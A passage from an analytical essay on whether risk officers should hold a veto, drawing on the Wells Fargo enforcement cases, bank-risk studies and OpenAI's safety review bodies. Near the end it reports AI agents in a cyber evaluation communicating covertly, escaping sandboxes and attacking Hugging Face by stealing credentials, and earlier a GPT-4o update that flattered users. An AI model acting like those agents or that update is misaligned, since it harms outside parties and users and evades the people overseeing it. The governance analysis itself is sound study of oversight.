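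She also argued that her superiors already knew about the misconduct. Hsu thought this was irrelevant, because a superior who knows about a problem may not know how large it is or whether the controls work. Loughlin testified that he did not learn of the thresholds used to monitor staff until April 2015, and that he found them "troubling".

Russ Anderson said she had challenged the goals in conversation. Hsu gave this no weight because he found nothing in the record to support it. If a risk officer can object but not veto, a dated memo recording the objection may be the only proof that the officer did the job.

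It isn't clear that a stronger objection would have worked. Regional managers had complained about the goals for years without persuading Tolstedt, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, was the sales model's main champion. But the directors say they learned of the 5,300 firings only when the bank settled with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney in September 2016. Wells Fargo announced the end of the goals on 13 September, days after the settlements. By then the bank also faced $190 million in penalties and a public scandal, so the number of firings alone might not have moved the board a year or two earlier.

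A written criterion might have helped Russ Anderson more than better arguments. Consultants working for the directors found that the share of new accounts receiving more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests that staff were selling accounts people didn't want. If the bank had banned any increase in sales goals while that share was below 85%, she could have blocked an increase by reporting the figure, without any general authority over the goals.

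### Can an officer without a veto fairly be punished?

The case for punishing her depends on the finding. Misleading an examiner is wrong whatever power an officer has, and she could have given an accurate count of firings without a veto. Punishing her for failing to escalate is also fair, because she had the power to do so. Wells Fargo's directors made a similar distinction in their own sanctions, treating senior Community Bank leaders who had made good-faith efforts to challenge the goals differently from those they fired.

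The finding about ineffective controls is harder to defend. Hsu based it partly on the large amount of misconduct, which he took as proof that the controls had failed to prevent it. But he also found that the sales goals were driving the misconduct, and Russ Anderson didn't control those. An officer who has to contain the effects of someone else's decision can do competent work and still fail. The finding is fairer on detection, because she managed the monitoring team and could be expected to know how little it caught.

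The OCC also pursued two people from the third line, chief auditor David Julian and audit director Paul McLinko. The OCC (2025) found that they had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and had not escalated it adequately. Auditors can't abolish a sales goal, but they decide what to audit, so the finding about planning concerns a power they had. McLinko's lawyer said his client had done nothing wrong.

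All three then settled for a small fraction of what Hsu had ordered, or for nothing.

| Officer | Penalty sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Settled later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | Nothing, and no ban |
| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

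Reg Report's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025) gives the earlier figures for the auditors, and the OCC (2025) announced their settlements in April. The auditors admitted nothing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Russ Anderson's consent order followed on 22 October and superseded the January orders, as Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) reported. Both sides had filed written arguments in her appeal, but they agreed to dismiss it before a hearing (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, *Stipulation of Dismissal*, 2025). She remains under a personal cease-and-desist order, which the OCC (2025) listed in November. If she returned to banking, she would have to show the consent order to her new employer's president or chief executive.

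Russ Anderson told American Banker that the drop from $10 million to zero "tells you everything you need to know" (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*). An OCC spokesperson said all the agency's actions in the affair had been warranted and noted that Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars in pay. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who had heard the case, guessed that the OCC had expected to lose in the federal courts, which have become less friendly to agencies that try cases before their own judges.

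The settlement therefore doesn't show that she was innocent, or that a risk officer without a veto can't be held liable. The OCC also wasn't a neutral judge, because it both brought the charges and decided them, and it had faced questions about why it hadn't caught the misconduct sooner.

The final amounts do not reliably show who was most to blame. Loughlin, the CRO, had settled earlier for $1.25 million, more than eight times what the three who fought their cases paid in total. Stumpf paid $17.5 million. American Banker estimated that the three defences had cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $100 million, which the bank's insurance covered. A risk officer without such insurance could hardly have fought a case for so long.

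### The British test

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager, including the CRO, has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. The original legislation would have required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed this requirement in an Act of May 2016.

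What is reasonable depends on the manager's power. If a CRO can only escalate, a prompt written warning to the right people may be enough. A CRO with a veto who sees the same danger may have to use it. In the Monday example, it would be fair to penalise an escalation-only officer for leaving the missing misuse test out of the report to the chief executive. If the officer reported it and the chief executive read the report and still decided to launch, it would not be fair to penalise the officer for that decision.

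Written statements of duties might also have shortened the argument at Wells Fargo. Tolstedt's statement would presumably have covered the sales goals, and Russ Anderson's would have covered monitoring and escalation. Russ Anderson complained that nobody had defined the legal standard for credible challenge, and Hsu had to rely on the bank's internal policies to answer her. The EU is moving in a similar direction. The EBA has proposed a revision that would require a documented statement of role and duties for every board member, senior manager and holder of a key function.

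A clear statement can't remove the incentive to be overcautious. An officer who risks a personal fine for staying silent, but nothing for raising a false alarm, will be tempted to escalate every doubt. If a board receives two hundred warnings a month, it will probably read few of them carefully, and it may miss the one about the sales goals.

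## What a second approver changes: arithmetic and lending data

A company deciding whether to give its risk officer a veto needs to know how often each approver errs, how many proposals are harmful and how much damage a harmful launch does. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible people's judgements. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it, and in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad proposals but also fewer good ones. A risk officer's veto creates a two-level hierarchy, while a drug company that can try one ethics board after another benefits from a polyarchy because it needs only one approval.

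### One hundred proposals

Suppose a company considers 100 proposals, 90 sound and 10 harmful. The business head approves 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the harmful ones. The risk officer would approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the harmful ones. Assume for now that their mistakes are unrelated, so the officer is as likely to catch a harmful proposal the business head approved as one the business head rejected.

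If the business head decides alone, the company launches 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 sound proposals and 10 × 0.4 = 4 harmful ones on average. If the officer has a veto, the company launches 85.5 × 0.9 = 76.95 sound proposals and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 harmful ones. The veto therefore prevents 3.2 harmful launches and blocks 8.55 sound ones.

The officer objects 11.75 times in all, and 73% of those objections are mistaken. Even a good officer can have this record, because sound proposals are so common that a 10% error rate on them produces most of the objections. But a chief executive who reviews the record will see that the officer's objections were usually wrong, and may start to routinely overrule them unread.

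Now suppose the officer can only escalate, and the chief executive settles each dispute. One chief executive might overturn 75% of objections regardless of merit. A more discerning one might overturn 90% of mistaken objections but only 30% of valid ones.

| Who decides | Sound launches | Harmful launches |
|---|---|---|
| Business head alone | 85.50 | 4.00 |
| Officer has a veto | 76.95 | 0.80 |
| Chief executive overturns 75% of all objections | 83.36 | 3.20 |
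| Chief executive overturns 90% of mistaken and 30% of valid objections | 84.65 | 1.76 |
| Either the business head or the officer can approve | 89.55 | 5.20 |

### How costly must a harmful launch be?

Let *c* be the cost of one harmful launch, measured in sound launches. If *c* is 5, the company would give up five sound launches to avoid one harmful one. Let *m* be the fraction of mistaken objections that the chief executive overturns, and *v* the fraction of valid ones. Compared with a veto, escalation adds 8.55*m* sound launches and 3.2*v* harmful ones, so the veto is better when

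c × 3.2v > 8.55m, or c > 2.67 × m/v.

For the chief executive who ignores merit, *m* = *v*, so the veto is better if the loss from a harmful launch is more than about 2.7 times the gain from a sound one. For the discerning chief executive, *m*/*v* is 3, which raises that threshold to about 8.

Overturning objections regardless of merit is never the best policy here. On average, it gives the same results as ignoring the officer at random three times out of four. The company would do better with no officer if *c* is below 2.7, and with a veto if *c* is above 2.7. The discerning chief executive does better than either alternative when *c* is between about 0.4 and 8.

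The case for escalation therefore depends on whether the chief executive can tell a valid objection from a mistaken one. Having time to read the evidence and speaking directly with the officer should help. A chief executive who hears about the dispute only from the product head may do little better than chance. If the most dangerous products are also the most profitable, *m*/*v* could even fall below 1, because the chief executive would be most inclined to overturn the valid objections.

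The model leaves out the time that checking takes, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) lists among the drawbacks of deciding by committee. It also treats the proposals as fixed, but a product team that expects a refusal may improve its plan or hide the problem.

### When both approvers miss the same thing

The officer's and business head's mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated if they read the same test results. Let ρ be the correlation between their decisions on harmful proposals. The probability that both approve one is

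0.4 × 0.2 + ρ√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 + 0.196ρ.

With ten harmful proposals and no correlation, 0.8 get past both people. At ρ = 0.3, about 1.4 do. The highest possible ρ in this example is about 0.61, which occurs when the business head has also approved every harmful proposal the officer would approve. Then 2 get through. The officer's own accuracy is unchanged, but the veto now stops only half of the business head's four mistakes, compared with four-fifths when there is no correlation.

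By contrast, overlap on sound proposals helps the company. If the officer would also refuse every sound proposal that the business head refuses, the company launches 81 sound proposals instead of 76.95. With the greatest possible overlap on both kinds, it launches 4.05 more sound proposals and 1.2 more harmful ones than it would if the officer's mistakes were unrelated to the business head's. Unrelated mistakes are better for the company if a harmful launch loses more than about 3.4 times what a sound one earns. The company could therefore gain from paying for the officer's own testers, even if they were no better than the product team's.

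### Mortgages at a European bank

The best evidence that a risk officer's veto can reduce harm comes from mortgage lending. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied a large European bank where only some mortgages needed a risk manager's approval. A 2014 manuscript of the article covers 76,372 applications made between February 2008 and September 2011.

Loan officers entered each applicant's details into software, which calculated a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 and the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could approve safer-looking applications themselves. For 8,512 riskier ones, a risk manager made the final decision, usually within a day or two. The bank paid loan officers for the volume they lent and gave risk managers a fixed salary, and it treated excessive defaults as a failure of risk management. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications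 they saw.

In May 2009 the bank extended the approval rule to more applications. Berg compared these with applications the change didn't affect, before and after that date. The odds that a newly covered loan would default within two years fell by almost 60% relative to the others.

Berg then compared borrowers just either side of the new line. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the property, applicants with a rating of 6 needed a risk manager's approval, and those with the better rating of 5 didn't. The borrowers rated 5 defaulted more often, at 4.36% against 2.54%. After allowing for the general trend across ratings, he estimated that the risk managers had cut the default rate by 2.8 percentage points. There was no such drop between the two ratings before May 2009.

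Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that the risk managers caused the improvement. The bank's staff told Berg that the bank did not use the line for any other purpose, such as pricing. Some loan officers had altered their inputs to avoid a review, but when Berg corrected for this, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 points.

To lower the default rate, risk managers must have picked out worse loans or discouraged loan officers from submitting them. Refusing applications at random would have reduced the number of defaults, but not the share of loans that defaulted. Berg favours the explanation that risk managers and loan officers had different incentives, partly because the effect was as large for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. In slides for a 2014 talk, he compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argues against a proposed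 saint. The advocate's presence keeps the other side honest, even though he knows no more than anyone else and the Church rarely rejects a candidate.

Most refusals were probably still mistaken, in that the borrower would have kept paying. Berg estimated that 15% of rejected loans would have defaulted within two years. His formula actually gives 10% if risk managers rejected a third of applicants, as he assumes, but 15% if they rejected 20%, the rate he reports elsewhere. Refusing these loans could still make sense, because the bank earned a margin of only about 1% a year. At the 10% figure, about 5% of the rejected loans would have defaulted each year. If the bank recovered 69% of each, as it expected to on average for loans that needed approval, it would have lost about 1.6% a year.

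Berg compared giving risk managers a veto to having no second approver, so his data can't show whether the bank would have done better or worse if a branch director could have overruled the risk managers.

### What the second approver doesn't see

These risk managers never spoke to borrowers. They worked from electronic documents and what the loan officer told them by email and telephone, so a false figure could mislead both the officer and the manager. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that loan officers commonly manipulated the supposedly hard data behind credit ratings. Low performers did it more towards the end of the year, and the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

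Checking can encourage this. Berg cites Brown and colleagues, who found that loan officers responded to internal risk controls by exaggerating the *soft information* in an application, such as their impression of the borrower. In the 100-proposal example, such exaggeration would make the risk officer more likely to approve the same harmful proposals as the business head. The mortgage results suggest that a veto can be worth having despite this behaviour, at least where the bank also collects incomes, debts and property values that a reviewer can check.

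### Do banks with powerful risk officers take less risk?

Other researchers have compared whole banks, which brings in large decisions as well as single loans but makes cause much harder to establish. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. It combined six facts:

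- whether the bank had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. Between 1995 and 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. That is equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher returns during 2007 and 2008.

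This is a correlation, and a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by following the same banks over time, among other methods, but they concede that cause is very difficult to separate from changes in a bank's appetite for risk. They also found that banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its controls.

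Ellul and Yerramilli also report that *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found mortgages were less likely to default if the lender's risk manager earned a larger share of the top five executives' total pay. This too is only a correlation. There is also some doubt about whose pay was measured, because elsewhere in their manuscript Ellul and Yerramilli describe a similar measure by Keys and colleagues as one of the chief financial officer's power.

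A change in US law allowed a better test of causation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a CRO as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) tracked 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that the law forced to change with those that already complied when it passed. Risk fell in both groups, but it didn't fall further in the 14 banks that had to add a committee.

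Banks that had to add a CRO did worse than the comparison group on the daily volatility of their shares, by 23% of the typical level. But only four banks had to add a CRO, while 19 already had one, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reports no evidence that either requirement affected risk.

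In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues likewise found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to create a committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law required it had lower risk, especially if its members had expertise in risk. This difference would be expected if careful banks appoint effective committees, and if a legal requirement can make a bank create a committee without making the bank more careful.

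A new risk officer may also make colleagues bolder. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO. They attributed this to *moral licensing*, in which people feel freer to take risks once they have done something responsible.

Only Berg's study covers risk staff who had the power to refuse, and the effect there was large. The evidence on voluntary and compulsory CRO appointments doesn't show what a veto does. A bank could comply with the law by hiring a CRO whom everyone ignored, and Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures pay and status rather than the right to refuse.

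### From defaults to disasters

Berg could measure the veto's effect because the bank made thousands of similar loans and learned within two years which ones had gone bad. His comparison on either side of the approval line used 6,212 loans. Suppose one launch in 1,000 ends in disaster and a veto halves the rate. A researcher would need about 47,000 launches with the veto and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them would take more than 500 years at the 2025 pace of 178 US space launches and re-entries a year.

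When harmful proposals are rarer, a veto also blocks more sound ones for each disaster it prevents. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and everyone's error rates stay the same, the officer blocks about 300 sound proposals for every harmful one. The break-even value of *c* rises from 2.7 to about 300 for the chief executive who ignores merit, and from 8 to about 890 for the discerning one. A mortgage default could never cost as much as 890 good mortgages earn, but for a launch that might kill hundreds of people, *c* could easily be higher than 890. However, nobody has observed enough disasters to know the error rates, so anyone who uses the formula for such a launch has to guess most of the inputs.

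A bank also loses its own money when a borrower stops paying, so its executives have a reason to want bad loans refused. Much of the harm from a dangerous product, however, may fall on people outside the company. In the original example, suppose a harmful launch costs the company as much as 5 sound launches bring in, but the total loss, including outsiders' losses, equals what 50 bring in. A discerning chief executive who counts only the company's losses will prefer to keep the final say, while the people at risk would be better off if the risk officer had a veto.

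## OpenAI's safety advisers and board committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two bodies that review its releases. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, examines the evidence on a new model and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, may reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. It can halt a release, and its members must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide. If a launch would harm outsiders far more than OpenAI, the committee is better placed than the chief executive to weigh the full harm, provided it hears about the launch in time.

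### Two launches that got past reviewers

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had earlier shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before their public release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the tests had used an OpenAI model.

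Keach Hagey described another dispute from the same year in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Kokotajlo and Toner were critics of Altman by the time these reports appeared, though Microsoft's confirmation supports Kokotajlo's account. In India, Microsoft went ahead without asking the safety board rather than overruling it, which is possible whenever the people launching a product also control whether the reviewer hears about it.

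On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and angry impulses. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery. It launched the update because of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

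The testers had only an impression to set against the numbers that supported a launch. OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the user trials look good. That gives reviewers more room for judgement, but it doesn't settle whose concerns are enough to block a launch.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can decide

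OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets the rules for the most dangerous models. It covers only *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability creates a new kind of danger and needs adequate safeguards during development too. Flattering users falls outside all three categories, so this framework wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update.

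Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a *Capabilities Report*. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether to seek more evidence, such as a laboratory study by outside experts. Test scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group also uses "holistic judgment". For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a *Safeguards Report* on how someone could still cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones.

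The advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Under Appendix B of the framework, this person makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse Leadership's decision.

Suppose the group receives the report for the Monday launch on Friday and notices the misuse that nobody tested. It can ask for the missing test, but the chief executive can launch on Monday before anyone has run it. An officer with the power to hold a launch could delay it until the result was in. The rule against filibusters reasonably prevents a slow or divided group from blocking a release without ever stating an objection, but it also applies when the group is slow because the product team handed over its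 evidence late.

The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. A member who opposes a profitable launch may therefore not be reappointed. A chief risk officer at a bank that follows the Basel principles is harder to remove.

Appendix B doesn't give the group a right to take a rejected recommendation to the board, so in effect its right to escalate stops at the chief executive. The board's committee can demand reports, but it would have to know there was something to ask about. The OCC's heightened standards, by contrast, require a bank's head of risk to tell the board about a significant disagreement with the chief executive. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and this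 provision makes a dispute harder to hide.

The group has more influence over the criteria than over any single launch. It approves the *threat models*, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when staff can't tell. If it decides that a modest update needs a full review, the product team must produce the reports. But it can only recommend changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on those too.

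### A framework under revision

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had apparently not published a replacement by mid-November.

A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. It refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides on a release.

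How the two documents relate is disputed. OpenAI describes the older framework as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, calls the newer one "watered-down". It points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but that this framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a Critical model and largely applies to models that OpenAI has released. The Safety Advisory Group's job of judging thresholds and safeguards also appears only in the older document. On this reading, OpenAI left its stricter commitments voluntary.

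Neither text gives the board's committee a vote on changes to the rules. In 2024 OpenAI promised a framework with defined criteria for successful launches, which the committee would approve. Under the 2026 document, staff present "material updates" to the committee "for oversight", which might mean anything from asking for its consent to sending it a copy.

### A committee that must ignore profits

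OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, and Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

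The committee could now, "along with the full board", place a hold on a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. The wording does not make clear whether the committee could do this if the rest of the board disagreed.

Its position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and extracted commitments in return for not objecting. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI has four paragraphs on safety decisions:

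- **Paragraph 8** concerns motives. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
- **Paragraph 9** makes the committee part of the nonprofit and promises it a contract with "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
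- **Paragraph 10** keeps the committee's chair off the corporation's board but lets the chair attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- **Paragraph 11** lets the committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the risk thresholds would permit release.

According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's statement contains matching commitments.

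Paragraph 11 gives the committee a power based on judgement. In the Monday example, the committee could stop the launch because of the untested misuse, even though the model had passed every test the criteria required. The Safety Advisory Group might reach the same view, but it could only recommend a delay.

Under paragraph 8, a director should count the whole loss from a bad launch, including harm to outsiders, not only the company's share. But the paragraph doesn't require caution. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that a safer future is one where power over AI is widely shared, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Directors who believe this could sincerely conclude that releasing a powerful model serves humanity, and the release would also make the company money. The paragraph rules out financial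 gain as a reason for launching, but a regulator would find it hard to show that a director had secretly relied on it.

| Body | What it can do about a release | Who can set its decision aside |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more tests or better safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Approve or refuse | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards, delay or halt | Nobody in the for-profit company; possibly the nonprofit's full board |

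The committee's power is close to a binding veto, because Altman can't lawfully ignore a contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit's full board might be able to reverse the committee's decisions or reduce its powers. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing those powers, but the paragraph that requires this notice doesn't require his consent. The notice is still a useful deterrent, because a director couldn't materially weaken the committee without a regulator knowing.

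It also matters whether a release needs the committee's approval or the committee can only halt it. A release that needs approval waits until the committee acts, whereas one that the committee can only halt goes ahead if the members are travelling or haven't heard about it. Paragraph 9 suggests that approval is required, while paragraph 11 suggests only a power to halt. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would presumably settle the question.

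### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified about the committee's use of its power in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model, and he reported no pushback.

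This is better evidence than a written power alone, because the committee acted and the company complied. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal delays. A committee that can withhold its final review until it gets the data has the practical power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks under the filibuster rule.

But nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. A lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Kolter also had reason to present the committee as effective, because he was describing its work in a case about whether OpenAI's leaders had been faithful to its mission.

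### Staff, overlapping boards and undefined scope

Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI has honoured the committee's power to halt releases, but doubts whether the committee can use it well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement with California requires the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it provides.

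The committee seems to depend on the people it oversees for its facts. According to OpenAI's 2024 description, company leaders brief the committee on major releases, and representatives of the safety and security teams have "regular engagement" with it. The Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the committee may therefore all be working from the same test results. If the tests miss a danger, all three could easily miss it too. The committee could reduce this problem with two or three people who answered only to Kolter and could choose a few tests to repeat. They would give it facts that nobody in the corporation had selected.

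The critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. The others have to consider stockholders' interests in most decisions but ignore them in safety decisions. The agreement required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In July, OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer.

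Overlap between the boards helps because directors who sit on both will know about launch plans early. The overlap would be less worrying if most committee members came from outside the corporation, but only the chair does if the membership hasn't changed since OpenAI announced it in 2024.

Another complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which actions count as "safety and security". The phrase sets the scope of both the committee's approval right and the duty to ignore profits. Releasing a new flagship model surely counts, but a price cut that triples the number of users might not, nor might a contract with the Pentagon, an example given in Not For Private Gain. If the corporation's executives decide what counts, they also decide when they need approval.

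OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered these three points directly. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is unlikely to reassure the critics. Asked in the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, not oversight, so it would be unfair to read his answer as a denial that the committee matters. But it suggests that he doesn't think of the nonprofit first when he thinks of safety.

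### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in *sandboxes*, computing environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's reports, describes how the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private software.

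OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the weakness and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack began that weekend. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

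Resuming those tests was a launch decision in the broad sense, because it began an activity that exposed other people to risk. It didn't look like one to the people involved, because there was no product, no release date and apparently no meeting to approve it. The Preparedness Framework gives new models for release and powerful agents that OpenAI deploys internally as examples of what the Safety Advisory Group must review. Its examples don't include evaluations of unreleased models, but it does provide for reviews during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk.

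Paragraph 9 of the California agreement covers "model development and deployment", so the committee could arguably have demanded to approve the tests or ordered them to stop. It is unknown whether anyone told its members about the message board, the suspicious activity or the crashed server. A right to halt work is of little use if warning signs don't get past the engineers who are trying to finish an evaluation, just as Thiokol's objection went no higher than Level III the night before Challenger flew. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

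The California Attorney General sued over the incident in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the corporation and the nonprofit that oversees it. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has obstructed the state's investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

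OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He listed what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Rivals have had incidents too, but that is only a partial defence, because it doesn't explain why staff resumed the tests on 7 July.

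California Attorney General Rob Bonta has a stake in how people explain the attack because he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. The caption of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement. Perhaps those laws offer better remedies. It may also be hard to prove a breach of the agreement, which gives a committee the right to intervene but doesn't require anyone to tell it about a crashed server.

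### Stopping first and asking afterwards

On 27 June, uncertainty had favoured carrying on, but OpenAI changed that after the attack. It now monitors training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

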